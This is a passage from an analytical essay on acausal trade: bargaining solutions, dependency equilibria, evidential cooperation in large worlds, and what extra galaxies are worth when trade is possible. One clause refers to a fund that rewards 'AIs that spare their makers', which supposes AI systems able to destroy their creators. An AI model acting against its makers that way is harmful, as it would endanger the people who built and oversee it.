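In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each lives in a separate region. Each unit spent on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her, whoever spends it. Bob's aims have diminishing returns within each region, so $x$ units spent on them in one region are worth $\sqrt{2x}$ to him. If each spends everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. At that point Bob is using about 3.2 units for each further unit of value, while Alice could create the first bit of value for him in her region with almost no resources. In the deal Treutlein calculates, Alice and Bob each spend 1.85 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8.

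They spend the same amount on Bob because otherwise producing value for him would take fewer resources in one region than in the other, and both could gain by shifting some of the work. Treutlein proves more generally that, if returns diminish smoothly, the parties miss out on possible gains unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Setting the terms therefore means setting the weights, which work like an exchange rate between one party's values and another's.

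Oesterheld suggested setting the weights by rescaling each party's values so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. In his counterexample, one party can give up 1 unit of value to create 3 for another, who can do nothing useful in return. Both parties' values vary equally, so the rule requires the first party to make this sacrifice. A rational party would refuse to join on those terms, so Treutlein prefers to choose directly among the deals that benefit everyone.

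### The Nash bargaining solution

His preferred candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. If parties A and B would get $d_A$ and $d_B$ without a deal, they should choose the deal whose payoffs $u_A$ and $u_B$ maximise

$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

The Nash solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no gains unused, treats parties in the same position alike, gives the same result whatever units each party uses to measure its satisfaction, and gives the same result if unchosen options are removed. Economists have also reached the Nash solution by modelling haggling. If two parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small chance that talks collapse, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that chance shrinks.

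Treutlein adds that searches for the Nash solution return over ten times as many papers as searches for its main rival, though he allows that this may reflect Nash's fame. The number of human papers is weak evidence about which rule civilisations unfamiliar with Nash's work would use. The rule's simplicity is better evidence, since maximising a product of gains is an easy idea to find.

The rival to the Nash solution is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of 1975, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Treutlein's main objection to it concerns parties who share values. Suppose three parties have a surplus of 1 unit to divide, and two of them want exactly the same thing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared aim and half to the third party. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared aim, the same total the pair would have received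 if they had wanted different things.

### How holdings change the terms

The following example is original and extends the game from the start of this section. A now holds $R$ units, while B still holds 1. If A gives $a$ units and B gives $b$, A gains $3b - a$ and B gains $3a - b$, so the Nash solution maximises $(3b - a)(3a - b)$. A's payoff is then

$$u_A = \begin{cases} 5R & \text{if } R \le 0.6 \\ 3 & \text{if } 0.6 \le R \le 5/3 \\ R + 4/3 & \text{if } R \ge 5/3 \end{cases}$$

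When A has few resources, it gives all of them to B, and B gives five thirds as much in return. Each unit B gives is worth 3 to A, so an extra unit of A's own resources is worth 5 to A with trade, instead of 1 without it. At $R = 0.6$, B is giving its whole unit and can't give any more.

In the middle range both sides give everything. A's payoff stays at 3, and B gets the whole benefit of any extra unit A brings. For each unit A withheld, A would gain 1 and B would lose 3. Withholding therefore raises the product of the gains only when B's gain is more than three times A's, which happens once $R$ passes 5/3. Beyond that point A gives 5/3 units and keeps the rest, so each extra unit is worth its ordinary 1 to A.

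Two equal partners are in the middle range, where neither has reason to want more resources for the sake of the trade. A small party has the strongest reason to want more, provided its partner notices it. The Alignment Forum's entry on *acausal trade* points out that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. If A holds a thousandth of a unit, B gains only 0.0013 units from the deal and might use up more than that working out what A wants.

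Other rules give different results. In the series of online posts *Acausal trade* (2017), Stuart Armstrong uses a simpler one-for-one rule, under which a fair deal gives both sides the same gain. In this example, that means each side gives the same amount. An extra unit is worth 3 to A until A holds as much as B, and 1 after that. The table shows A's payoff under each rule.

| A's holding | No deal | Nash | Equal gains | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
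|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 6 | 5.14 |

Only the Nash solution has a range in which extra resources bring A nothing. Under all three rules, an extra unit is worth most to a party much smaller than its partner, and close to its ordinary value to a party much larger than its partner.

Armstrong proposed another rule in 2013, which divides each party's gain by the most it could have gained and maximises the sum. Treutlein rejects it because it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. In the example, if A holds 4 units, B has to give its whole unit and gets nothing back.

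### Whether the parties would keep to the deal

Game theorists usually consider an outcome stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party could gain by changing only its own strategy. (The Nash bargaining solution is a separate idea.) In the giving game, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to keep everything.

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proposed a test that takes correlation into account. A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for all the combinations of acts that the parties might choose. Every act that a party might choose must be at least as good for it as any alternative, given what each act indicates about the others. If $p(b_k \mid a_i)$ is the probability that Bob does $b_k$ given that Ann does $a_i$, and $u$ is Ann's payoff, the condition for Ann is

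$$\sum_k p(b_k \mid a_i)\,u(a_i,b_k) \;\ge\; \sum_k p(b_k \mid a_j)\,u(a_j,b_k)$$

for every act $a_i$ with positive probability and every alternative $a_j$. The same must hold for Bob.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that there is a 99 per cent chance that both cooperate and a 1 per cent chance that both defect. A player who cooperates can expect 2 and a player who defects can expect 1, so cooperating is better. It remains better as the chance of mutual cooperation approaches 100 per cent, which makes mutual cooperation a dependency equilibrium. Spohn needs the small chance of defection because, if the probability of defecting were exactly zero, there would be no way to say what defecting indicates about the other player's choice.

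Spohn had the idea 24 years before publishing it but put it aside because it seemed to involve a causal loop, with Ann's choice depending on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's. He later answered that a common cause can produce both players' states of mind, and so correlate their choices without either choice affecting the other. In *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus say that the choices remain causally independent and only the players' beliefs about them are entangled. Distant civilisations have no shared history to supply a common cause, so Treutlein relies on the similarity of their reasoning instead.

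Any deal at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proved this for two players, and Treutlein extended it to many parties who can give any amount and are unsure what the others want. The proof assigns almost all the probability to the deal and the small remainder to cases in which one party departs from it and the others fall back on the Nash equilibrium. Anyone considering departing then expects the others to keep everything, and so would do no better than under the deal. The Nash bargaining solution improves on the no-deal outcome for everyone, so it is a dependency equilibrium.

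However, so is every other deal that improves on the no-deal outcome. When each side holds 1 unit, even an exchange of 1 unit for a third of a unit qualifies, although one side gains nothing from it. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) notes that a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria. Dependency equilibria typically form continuous families, and *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a large gap in dimension between the two. The theorem shows that parties could consistently believe in the Nash solution, but it gives them no reason to believe in it over another deal.

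The proof also relies on rather convenient beliefs. Someone who gave 0.9 units instead of 1 would have to conclude that her partner was giving nothing, although it seems more natural to expect a similar partner to give 0.9 too. Even then, she would have a reason to give the full unit, since giving 0.9 would get her 2.8 instead of 3. But it is much less clear what she should expect from a partner with different holdings or options, because that partner is also trying to work out what to expect from her.

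### Uncertainty about who the partners are

Treutlein's full model has a civilisation in each of $n$ regions. Every civilisation has a type, which specifies its values and what it can do for others. It knows its own type but has only probabilities for the rest. If all the contributions to a party's values simply add up, the expected payoff of a civilisation of type $t$ is

$$EU_t = u_{t,t} + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\,u_{t',t}$$

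Here $u_{t',t}$ is the value that a civilisation of type $t'$ creates for one of type $t$, and $p(t' \mid t)$ is the probability that a civilisation of type $t$ assigns to any other civilisation being of type $t'$. With enough regions, what a civilisation does for itself hardly matters. The formula doesn't apply to someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings, because contributions to an average don't add up in this way.

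How common a type is affects its terms much as its holdings do, because a common type controls more regions. In one example, three quarters of civilisations are of the first type and everyone knows it. Without a deal, the common type can expect 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. The Nash solution, with each type's gain weighted by how common it is, raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39, a gain of 23 per cent for the common type and more than 50 per cent for the rare one. Equal weights would give about 0.88 and 0.48, which favours the rare type further. Treutlein adopts the unequal weights from earlier work by the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, partly because relabelling one type as two then makes no difference to the deal.

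Gains from trade shrink when civilisations of each type think that most others are like themselves. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" and illustrates it with two agents. An agent that has already created $x$ units of value for the other gives up $x$ of its own value per additional unit. When both are sure the other exists, each gives up 1/2 in total to create 1 unit for the other and receives 1 unit in return, for a net gain of 1/2. If each thinks the other exists only with probability $q$, each stops when the value it gives up per additional unit reaches $q$. It has then given up $q^2/2$ and expects $q \times q$ in return, for a net gain of $q^2/2$. Halving $q$ therefore cuts the gain to a quarter, because the partner is half as likely to exist and also gives half as much.

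Treutlein finds a similar effect when value grows with the square root of the resources spent, but a weaker one when it grows with the logarithm. The table shows the gain over no deal, calculated from his formulas for two equally common types.

| Chance that another civilisation is of the other type | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
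| 1/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, if this chance falls from a half to a quarter, each type cuts its spending on the other from half of its resources to a tenth. With logarithmic returns, each type still spends a quarter of its resources on the other. The first units spent do most of the good in this case, so 250 million units create about 93 per cent as much value as a billion. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this kind of situation "Paretotopia", because reaching any reasonable deal matters far more than getting a larger share.

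All these figures are based on the assumption that everyone starts with the same probabilities for how common each type is, and that their beliefs differ only because each has learned its own type. Treutlein thinks this is unrealistic, at least for humans, and warns that dropping the assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely.

### When some parties do better on their own

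With three or more parties, some may prefer a smaller deal among themselves. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of three parties gets 3 by acting alone. The first two can do a lot for each other, and would get 5 each by trading only with each other. They can also help the third party, but it can do very little for them. Under the Nash solution, the first two get 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67. The third party gives up nothing and gains 2.67, so the first two would do better to trade without it.

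The Nash solution depends on what a party could gain, regardless of how little it contributes. The other parties could therefore leave out anyone who hopes to profit from holding resources that others can't use.

If contributions add up and nobody makes threats, at least one deal is always stable, meaning that no group has reason to leave it. In this example, the first two parties could get 5 each and the third 3. But a stable deal may leave someone worse off than if nobody had traded. In a second example, the parties get 5, 5 and 15 without a deal, because what the first two do for themselves happens to benefit the third. If the first two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and the third drops to 5. Any deal that leaves everyone at least as well off as without a deal gives the first two less than 8 each, so they will leave it.

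Treutlein considers this a strong argument against starting the bargaining from a world without trade. He suggests starting instead from what each party could secure if the others made whichever efficient deals were worst for it. The third party would then start at 5 and could not insist on 15.

### Agents who might have existed

The deals described so far are between parties that exist or might exist. One could also make deals with agents who are known not to exist but could have. Suppose two value systems were equally likely to arise, and only the first did. Before anyone knew which would arise, both would have gained from a rule that whichever did should give up 1 unit to create 3 for the other, just as civilisations that don't yet know whether they are rich gain from a rule that the rich give. Afterwards, the one that arose loses 1 unit by following the rule and gets nothing in return.

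Armstrong leaves such deals out of his main analysis, arguing that an agent has no duty to values it merely could have had. He stresses that including them could radically change acausal trade, since everyone might end up maximising the same combination of all possible agents' values. He asks why agents would accept a deal that gives them nothing when they accept it, where they would get common probabilities for all possible agents, and how much effort they should make to exclude logically impossible agents. An updateless agent can answer the first question, because it follows whichever policy looked best beforehand, but not the other two.

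Including these agents would also weaken the case for holding resources. If A and B both maximised the plain sum of their values, each would give everything to the other. A would get 3 from B's unit whether A held 1 unit or 100, so A would gain nothing from holding more.

### Different scales and different rules

Armstrong's one-for-one rule works only if the parties compare their gains on the same scale. Suppose each holds 1 unit, but B measures its satisfaction in units half as large, which doubles its numbers. Equal gains now require B to give its whole unit and A to give only 5/7, although only B's way of counting has changed. If each side chose the scale that favoured itself, each would give 5/7 while expecting 1 in return, and get about 2.43 instead of 3. The Nash solution avoids this problem because doubling one party's numbers doubles the product of the gains for every deal, so the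 same deal still has the largest product.

Parties who follow different bargaining rules may miss a trade that would benefit both. If A holds 4 units, it gives 1.67 under the Nash solution and 1 under the equal-gains rule, while B gives its whole unit under both. If A follows equal gains and B follows Nash, the trade can still go ahead, with B getting 3 instead of the 5 it expected. But if B cooperates only when it predicts that A will meet B's terms, as in the trades based on simulation and proof, B keeps its unit and neither party gains anything.

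Partners who rely on similarity have another difficulty, because a party whose reasoning led it to the Nash solution has less evidence about parties whose reasoning led them to something else. According to *Acausal trade*, any such obstacle makes the trading network smaller. If half of possible partners use an incompatible rule, the expected gain under Armstrong's formula falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Treutlein lists the effect of conflicting rules among his open questions, so nobody knows how large the loss would be in a more realistic model.

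In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky suggests a way to limit the damage when parties disagree about what is fair. Suppose you think a fair deal gives 12 to each side, but the other party thinks this favours you and refuses. If you accept 11 for yourself and 13 for them, you reward their skewed idea of fairness and give others a reason to skew theirs. You can safely accept a deal that gives you 10 and them 11, because they do worse than they would have under your terms. Both sides lose something, but much less than they would with no deal. Distant parties could use this method only if each could predict what the other considers fair, as well as what it wants.

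Disagreements about terms matter least when one product can satisfy both sides. In an example from *Acausal trade*, one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, so both make green staples. Each gets nearly everything it wants from the other's region while giving up almost nothing in its own.

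## What an extra unit of resources is worth once trade is possible

The agent who likes staples and the agent who likes green objects can cooperate easily because green staples suit them both. When many parties value the same thing, they hardly need to agree on an exchange rate. But each party then benefits from everything the others make, even if it makes little itself. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument for holding wealth, that a party who brings more to a trade gets more out of it. A trade can make everyone in it far better off without giving any of them a reason to want more resources.

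### A million galaxy owners

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) models this kind of trade. It distinguishes idiosyncratic goods, which only one agent or very few value, from consensus goods, which many agents value at least a little no matter where the goods exist. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each owner values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the consensus good and cares almost nothing for simulations of other people.

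If each owner values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of the consensus good at 0.001, then without trade every owner makes simulations and gets 1. If they all make the consensus good instead, it fills a million galaxies, and each owner gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Any one of them could then gain 0.999 by switching back to simulations while the others kept making the consensus good. Forethought thinks taxes are the best available way to deal with this temptation among people who can contact one another.

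By finding a product that suits them both, two parties with linear preferences can at most double what they get. The gain from consensus goods has no such limit, because it grows with the number of people who take part.

A more detailed example has 10 billion people who share 100 trillion dollars equally. Each person's utility is

$$u_i = \sqrt{x_i} + 0.025\,y_i + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g$$

where $x_i$ is her spending on basics such as food and shelter, $y_i$ is her spending on simulations of herself, and $g$ is everyone's total spending on the consensus good.

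Without coordination, she spends 400 dollars on basics and the other 9,600 on simulations, because beyond 400 dollars, another dollar of basics adds less to her utility than the 0.025 she would get from simulations. With coordination, when she gives a dollar to the consensus good, everyone else gives a dollar too, and the resulting 10 billion dollars add 0.05 to her utility. This is more than she gets from a dollar of simulations, and more than she gets from another dollar of basics once she has spent 100 dollars on them, so she gives the remaining 9,900 to the consensus good.

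| Who decides | Basics | Own simulations | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. The gain is much less than a thousandfold because people here value simulations 5 billion times as much as the consensus good, and there are only 10 billion people. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

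### The multiplier from distant agents

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could produce the same result without taxes. If an agent moves a dollar from simulations to the consensus good, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same, and she values what they all make. If she spends the dollar on simulations, she values only her own and perhaps those that her exact copies make. Forethought measures the advantage with a ratio:

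$$\frac{\text{correlated agents who share her consensus values}}{\text{correlated agents who share her idiosyncratic values}}$$

Strictly, an agent should weight the others in proportion to how closely their choices are correlated with hers. Someone who values simulations a thousand times as much as the consensus good should switch to funding the consensus good if the ratio is above 1,000. Forethought thinks the ratio could exceed $10^{30}$. Free-riding is no longer tempting, because an agent who keeps her dollar should expect the others to keep theirs. Even a dictator who owned everything on Earth would have a reason to fund consensus goods.

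Finnveden reaches a far smaller number in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* (2023). He asks how much ECL adds to the value of helping a random civilisation, compared with helping one's own values. Let $f$ be the average overlap between one's own values and those of other civilisations, and let $b/a$ be the strength of one's correlation with agents who have different values, relative to agents who have the same ones. The multiplier is

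$$1 + \frac{1-f}{f} \cdot \frac{b}{a}$$

Finnveden guesses that $f$ is about 0.18 and $b/a$ about one third, which gives a multiplier of roughly 2.5. He calls these inputs terrible, but expects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

The two estimates differ so much because they assume different starting values. Finnveden considers someone who already cares about the whole universe and shares almost a fifth of what a typical civilisation wants. Even if this person were equally correlated with everyone, their multiplier could not exceed 1/0.18, or about 5.6. An agent who starts out wanting simulations of one particular person has far more to gain by switching, because hardly anyone else in the universe wants those simulations.

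Both estimates depend on how strongly an agent's choices correlate with those of agents who have different values. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, give an example with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can either take 1 dollar for its own values or have 3 dollars split equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice raises the chance that each agent who shares your values chooses the same way by 0.2 percentage points, and raises it by 0.1 points for each of the others. Taking the dollar brings your values about 21 dollars in expectation, and sharing brings them about 30.

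As in Treutlein's model, the ratio of the two correlations matters much more than their size. With these payoffs, sharing is the better choice only if your correlation with the other agents is at least about a third as strong as your correlation with like-minded ones. Finnveden suggests in *Implications of ECL* (2023) that the ratio among humans is at least a tenth. At exactly a tenth, sharing would bring only about 6.60 dollars, and the sum to be shared would have to rise from 3 dollars to about 9.60 to make sharing the better choice.

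DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. Jim Buhler makes a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), though he no longer stands by all of it. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents use compatible decision theories, revise their beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even the same person on two different days might not meet these conditions, if she heard the same fact from different people or in a different mood. Two agents who did meet them would probably have similar origins, and therefore similar values.

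This is a serious objection to trade between rival moral views. It is weaker against a switch from selfish goods to consensus goods, because someone very like you still wants simulations of himself rather than of you. Even if you were correlated only with people who share your whole moral outlook, you could still have a large multiplier, as long as few of them are exact copies of you.

### Decisions and possessions

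Forethought focuses on how people should spend what they have and doesn't calculate what one more galaxy would be worth to one of the million owners, but the answer follows from its figures. Suppose an owner gets an extra galaxy by luck while all the others are making the consensus good. Nobody else's holdings grow as a result, so if she uses it for the consensus good too, there are 1,000,001 galaxies of it, and her utility rises from 1,000 to 1,000.001. If she fills the galaxy with simulations of herself instead, it adds 1, the same as it would have added without trade.

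The trade therefore makes her a thousand times better off but doesn't make a lucky galaxy any more valuable to her. If a tax or an agreement requires her to use that galaxy for the consensus good, it is worth a thousandth of what it would have been worth to her without the trade.

Correlation with distant agents does not change this. Her decision about how to use a lucky galaxy is evidence about how similar agents use theirs, and may well be a reason to choose the consensus good. But those agents would have had their lucky galaxies whether or not she had hers. Her luck might suggest that the universe is richer than she thought, which would be good news for everyone who values the consensus good, but it would not result from her decisions. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, only 3 cents of the 30 dollars come from your own 3 dollars, and the rest comes from what other agents do when you share.

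The multiplier thus attaches to decisions that others make when she does, and accumulating wealth can be a decision of this kind. Suppose that her decision to accumulate leads her to expect $N$ agents, including herself, to acquire one more galaxy each. Let $s$ be the fraction of those galaxies that ends up as an addition to the consensus good and would not have been one otherwise. Her gain is then

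$$0.001 \times N \times s$$

minus whatever she gives up to acquire her own galaxy. If all million owners acquire a galaxy and $s$ is 1, she gains 1,000. If her choice makes each of the others only 1 percentage point more likely to accumulate, $N$ is about 10,000 and she gains $10s$. If she gives up as much as a galaxy of simulations is worth to her, accumulating is worthwhile only when $s$ is above one tenth.

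$s$ depends on where the galaxies come from. A galaxy that nobody would have used counts in full. So does one bought from an owner who would have filled it with simulations of himself, as long as he doesn't use the proceeds to buy another. A galaxy bought from someone who would have used it to produce the consensus good anyway adds nothing.

Savers in a single civilisation may mostly be bidding against each other. In the auction where 500 trillion dollars bought 20 billion galaxies, doubling every bid would raise the average price per galaxy from 25,000 dollars to 50,000 and leave the number of galaxies the same. Saving adds galaxies only if it pays for something like earlier probes, which could reach galaxies before the expansion of space carries them out of range.

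The efforts of savers in separate civilisations may cancel out, even though the savers don't bid against each other. Finnveden imagines a supporter of faction A who can either fight faction B for influence or invest in something both factions value. Somewhere far away, a supporter of B probably faces the reverse situation and is thinking in a similar way. If the supporter of A fights, A gains on her planet, but she should expect B to gain on the other one. If she invests in what both factions value, she has reason to expect her counterpart to do the same. Finnveden concludes that ECL should somewhat weaken people's wish to acquire power themselves for impartial ends, though he thinks this matters little for today's most important contests.

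A correlated decision to accumulate is therefore most valuable when the other potential owners are selfish and have no interest in ECL. If Forethought is right that even quite selfish people would switch to consensus goods once they could coordinate, there would be less to gain from owning galaxies in their place. The multiplier can also apply to spending money on a shared aim today, because that decision can be correlated with other agents' decisions too.

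### When payment depends on delivery

An extra galaxy is worth much more if what distant partners give in return depends on how much they receive. *Universes can specialize* describes agents who earn "credit" by making what people elsewhere want, and spend it to have what they themselves want made wherever that is easiest. Suppose there are two regions, and in each a tonne of matter can make either one unit of what the locals value or ten units of what the other side values. If partners return one unit for each unit they get, an extra tonne brings its owner ten units instead of one, whether she acquired it by luck or by saving.

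In the bargain between A and B, an extra unit was worth this much more only while A was small. A person trading with vast numbers of partners would always be small compared with them all, so the value of each extra unit might hardly fall as she grew richer. The insurance deal between civilisations is somewhat similar, since a larger fund can reward more of the AIs that spare their makers.

But partners must predict how much each owner delivers, which is harder than predicting whether she cooperates at all. If a partner knows only that people like her tend to cooperate, he will do the same for her whether she owns one galaxy or two. If only one partner in a hundred can tell the difference, the extra tonne brings her 0.1 units through trade, less than the one unit she could make by using it herself. For trade to match that, at least a tenth of her partners must respond to the change.

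Competition between sellers could also take away their gain from trade. In an example from *Universes can specialize*, Alice lives in another universe and badly wants a particular QR code to exist in ours. She would pay a lot for it, but almost anyone here could make it, so competition would drive the price down to the cost of production. Resource owners should do better if Alice's universe wants so much of something that making enough would use up all our matter. The matter itself would then be scarce, and its owners could keep part of the gain.

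According to the post, a market may not be quite the right picture, since all the parties might instead agree on one combined set of values and pursue it everywhere. An owner would then earn no credit, and an extra galaxy would help her only in proportion to the weight her values already had in the combination. The parties might also agree to shift influence away from people who happen to hold power in their own universe, and to reward those who enlarge the total rather than seize a bigger share. A fortune made by outbidding others might then earn its owner nothing, even if partners could see exactly how large it was.

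### Where the result depends on preferences

All these sums assume that people value both kinds of goods linearly. Forethought is very unsure whether they will, and tests other possibilities.

People today often seem to give away a fixed share of what they have. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought, they rarely give much more. Someone like this would spend the same share on consensus goods even if coordination through trade let each unit of resources produce a million times as much of them. Forethought shows that this behaviour could result from a bargain within one person between a part that wants idiosyncratic goods and a part that wants consensus goods. If both parts value resources in the same way, the Nash bargaining solution gives each a constant share.

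The shares change if the part that wants consensus goods values them linearly while the other part values idiosyncratic goods logarithmically. Idiosyncratic goods then get about 16 per cent of a budget of 1,000 units in the bargain, but only about 5 per cent of a budget of a billion. If the owner were already very rich, an extra unit would go almost entirely to consensus goods.

The effect of diminishing returns depends on where they occur. Suppose each person wants only one unit of idiosyncratic goods. Every further unit she owns goes to the consensus good and adds the same small amount of value, so more wealth always has some use. But everyone satisfies their own wants first, so if $N$ people own $B$ units between them, they put $B - N$ into the consensus good, while a dictator with the same tastes would put in $B - 1$. With smoother diminishing returns, such as a square root, Forethought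 finds that a dictator spends less on consensus goods than a population that coordinates, but more than one that can't.

If the consensus good itself has diminishing returns, trade makes an extra galaxy worth less. Suppose the good's value grows with the square root of the total amount. If other people's contributions raise the total from one galaxy to a million, each extra galaxy adds a thousandth of what it would have added before. In a very large universe where such trade was common, the total could already be so large that a saver's contribution would add almost no value.

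Forethought correctly points out that such a person would still value her own contribution almost linearly, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough stretch. This describes the shape of her preferences but not their strength, so her second galaxy may add as much value as her first while both add very little.

The trade also works only if people's values partly overlap. If nobody shares any values, there is no consensus good to fund. If everybody wants the same things, they will fund them without trade, so trade doesn't change what an extra galaxy is worth. In between, people may prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to her nation at 0.01 per unit and a universal consensus good at 0.0001. With a billion fellow nationalists among 10 billion people, one unit from each participant is worth 10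 million to her if only the nationalists cooperate, and 1 million if everyone does. She will therefore join the nationalists rather than help outsiders fund universal goods.

### Whether linear preferences will win out

The argument for holding wealth is strongest for people with linear preferences, so it matters how common they will be and how much they will own. Forethought gives several reasons to expect them to control a lot. One is that people with any linear preferences will spend most of a large fortune on satisfying them, like the utilitarian who creates happy artificial minds. Another comes from population ethics. Among views that meet some standard technical conditions, only those that are linear in the number of people make the value of helping someone today independent of how much good exists in distant galaxies or the distant past.

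Forethought also argues that people with linear preferences may end up owning most resources even if they start with few, because they are more willing to take risks for a high average return. For example, they might give up a guaranteed claim near Earth for a much larger claim far away, where aliens may already have settled. More cautious people would gladly take the other side of the deal.

This works only if the risks are independent. Suppose that a million people with linear preferences start with one unit each and take ten gambles in a row, each with an even chance of tripling their holdings or losing everything. If each person's gambles are independent of everyone else's, about 977 people will end up with 59,049 units each, for a total of almost 58 million, compared with 1 million for an equally large group that never gambled. But if they all bet on the same ten coin tosses, there is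 only a 1 in 1,024 chance that any of them will have anything left.

In *Evolved Desires*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that natural selection makes creatures tolerant of risks that strike one member of a lineage at a time. But when a risk affects the whole lineage, he argues that selection favours logarithmic preferences, even if twice as many descendants now would mean twice as many in the distant future. The risk that aliens have settled distant galaxies is probably largely shared, because if aliens are common in one direction, they are likely to be common in others. Forethought's conclusion is therefore less secure for the gamble it uses as an example than for gambles that depend on local luck.

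If people with linear preferences come to own most resources, each of them will find it harder to buy more. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Better Futures* (2025) that someone who is not yet rich might settle for a comfortable life and leave distant galaxies to others. Once she is very rich, only her linear preferences will be left to satisfy, and a modest payment won't satisfy them. A bargain over space would then give small groups with unusual aims much less than the same bargain would today.

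### Reaching far richer universes

Our galaxies might also be valuable as a way to obtain much larger resources elsewhere. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom points out that the part of the universe we can reach could support an immense number of happy lives, and that many are lost for every year we delay settling it. He concludes that utilitarians should care more about ensuring that settlement happens than about how soon it happens. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Wei Dai argues that even the resources we can reach may be tiny compared with what other universes contain.

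Wei Dai starts from physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. If so, some universes can probably support vastly more computation than ours, and some of those contain simulations of our world. Our simulated counterparts would then make the same decisions we do, and those decisions might affect what happens outside the simulation. Our descendants could look for a flaw in the computer running the simulation or in the psychology of its builders. The simulators might also release them out of kindness or a wish for company. Dai also lists acausal trade as a possible route to influence. Even without a simulation, beings in another universe might work out what we would decide and act on it.

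In each case, a superintelligence descended from us would use part of our universe's resources to search for richer universes and work out how to influence them. This could make an extra galaxy extremely valuable. If success were worth $10^{30}$ galaxies, and adding one galaxy to the search raised the chance of success by one in $10^{20}$, that galaxy would be worth ten billion ordinary ones. But if a thousand galaxies were enough to complete the search, the next one would add nothing. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

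It is also unclear why a person should want to own the galaxies used for the search. If the search succeeded, everyone who shared the searchers' values would benefit, no matter who owned the galaxies. A lucky extra galaxy would be worth more than 0.001 to its owner only if the civilisation was short of resources for the search, or if the simulators rewarded owners individually.

An earlier idea of Dai's counts more directly against holding wealth in our universe. People who want as many happy lives as possible have most to gain from influence in very rich universes, while people with modest wants can be satisfied in a poorer one like ours. Before knowing which universe they were in, the two groups would have agreed that the first would give up influence in poor universes in return for more in rich ones. A utilitarian who acts as if this deal had been made should leave most of our galaxies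 to others. Dai acknowledges that utilitarians may not accept the argument, which requires them to keep the deal after learning that they are in a poorer universe. If they do accept it, trade makes local resources worth less to the people who would otherwise value them most.

Dai is not sure whether the hope of reaching richer universes is a form of Pascal's mugging. In that puzzle, a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for a small payment, and the size of the reward seems to justify paying however unlikely the stranger is to deliver. Dai replies that we don't have to pay anyone yet, and should only try to get into a position where we can work out what to do.

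Dai thinks that gaining from acausal trade depends mainly on good philosophical judgement. Our descendants might miss the possibility, miscalculate its value or fail to recognise what is worth wanting in an unfamiliar universe, and they could not use experiments to find their mistakes. Dai therefore wants AI systems whose philosophical ability keeps up with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes. A reader who reviewed Dai's post agreed that nobody with a present-day human brain should act mainly to influence other universes. If Dai and the reader are right, a civilisation that doubled its galaxies but reasoned badly about how to use them could still miss nearly all of the value.

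## Rival demands and threats

A civilisation that reasons badly about acausal trade could suffer harm as well as miss the gains. It might spend its galaxies pleasing a partner that doesn't exist and anger a real one, or it might make itself a target for threats. If either danger is large, the civilisation would have done better to ignore distant parties.

### The many-gods objection

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Denis Diderot answered that an imam could reason in the same way. This is the many-gods objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* recounts how easy it is to think of more possible gods. For every number, there could be a god who likes contemplating that number above all else.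 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* adds the "Professor's God", who rewards people for staying sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest.

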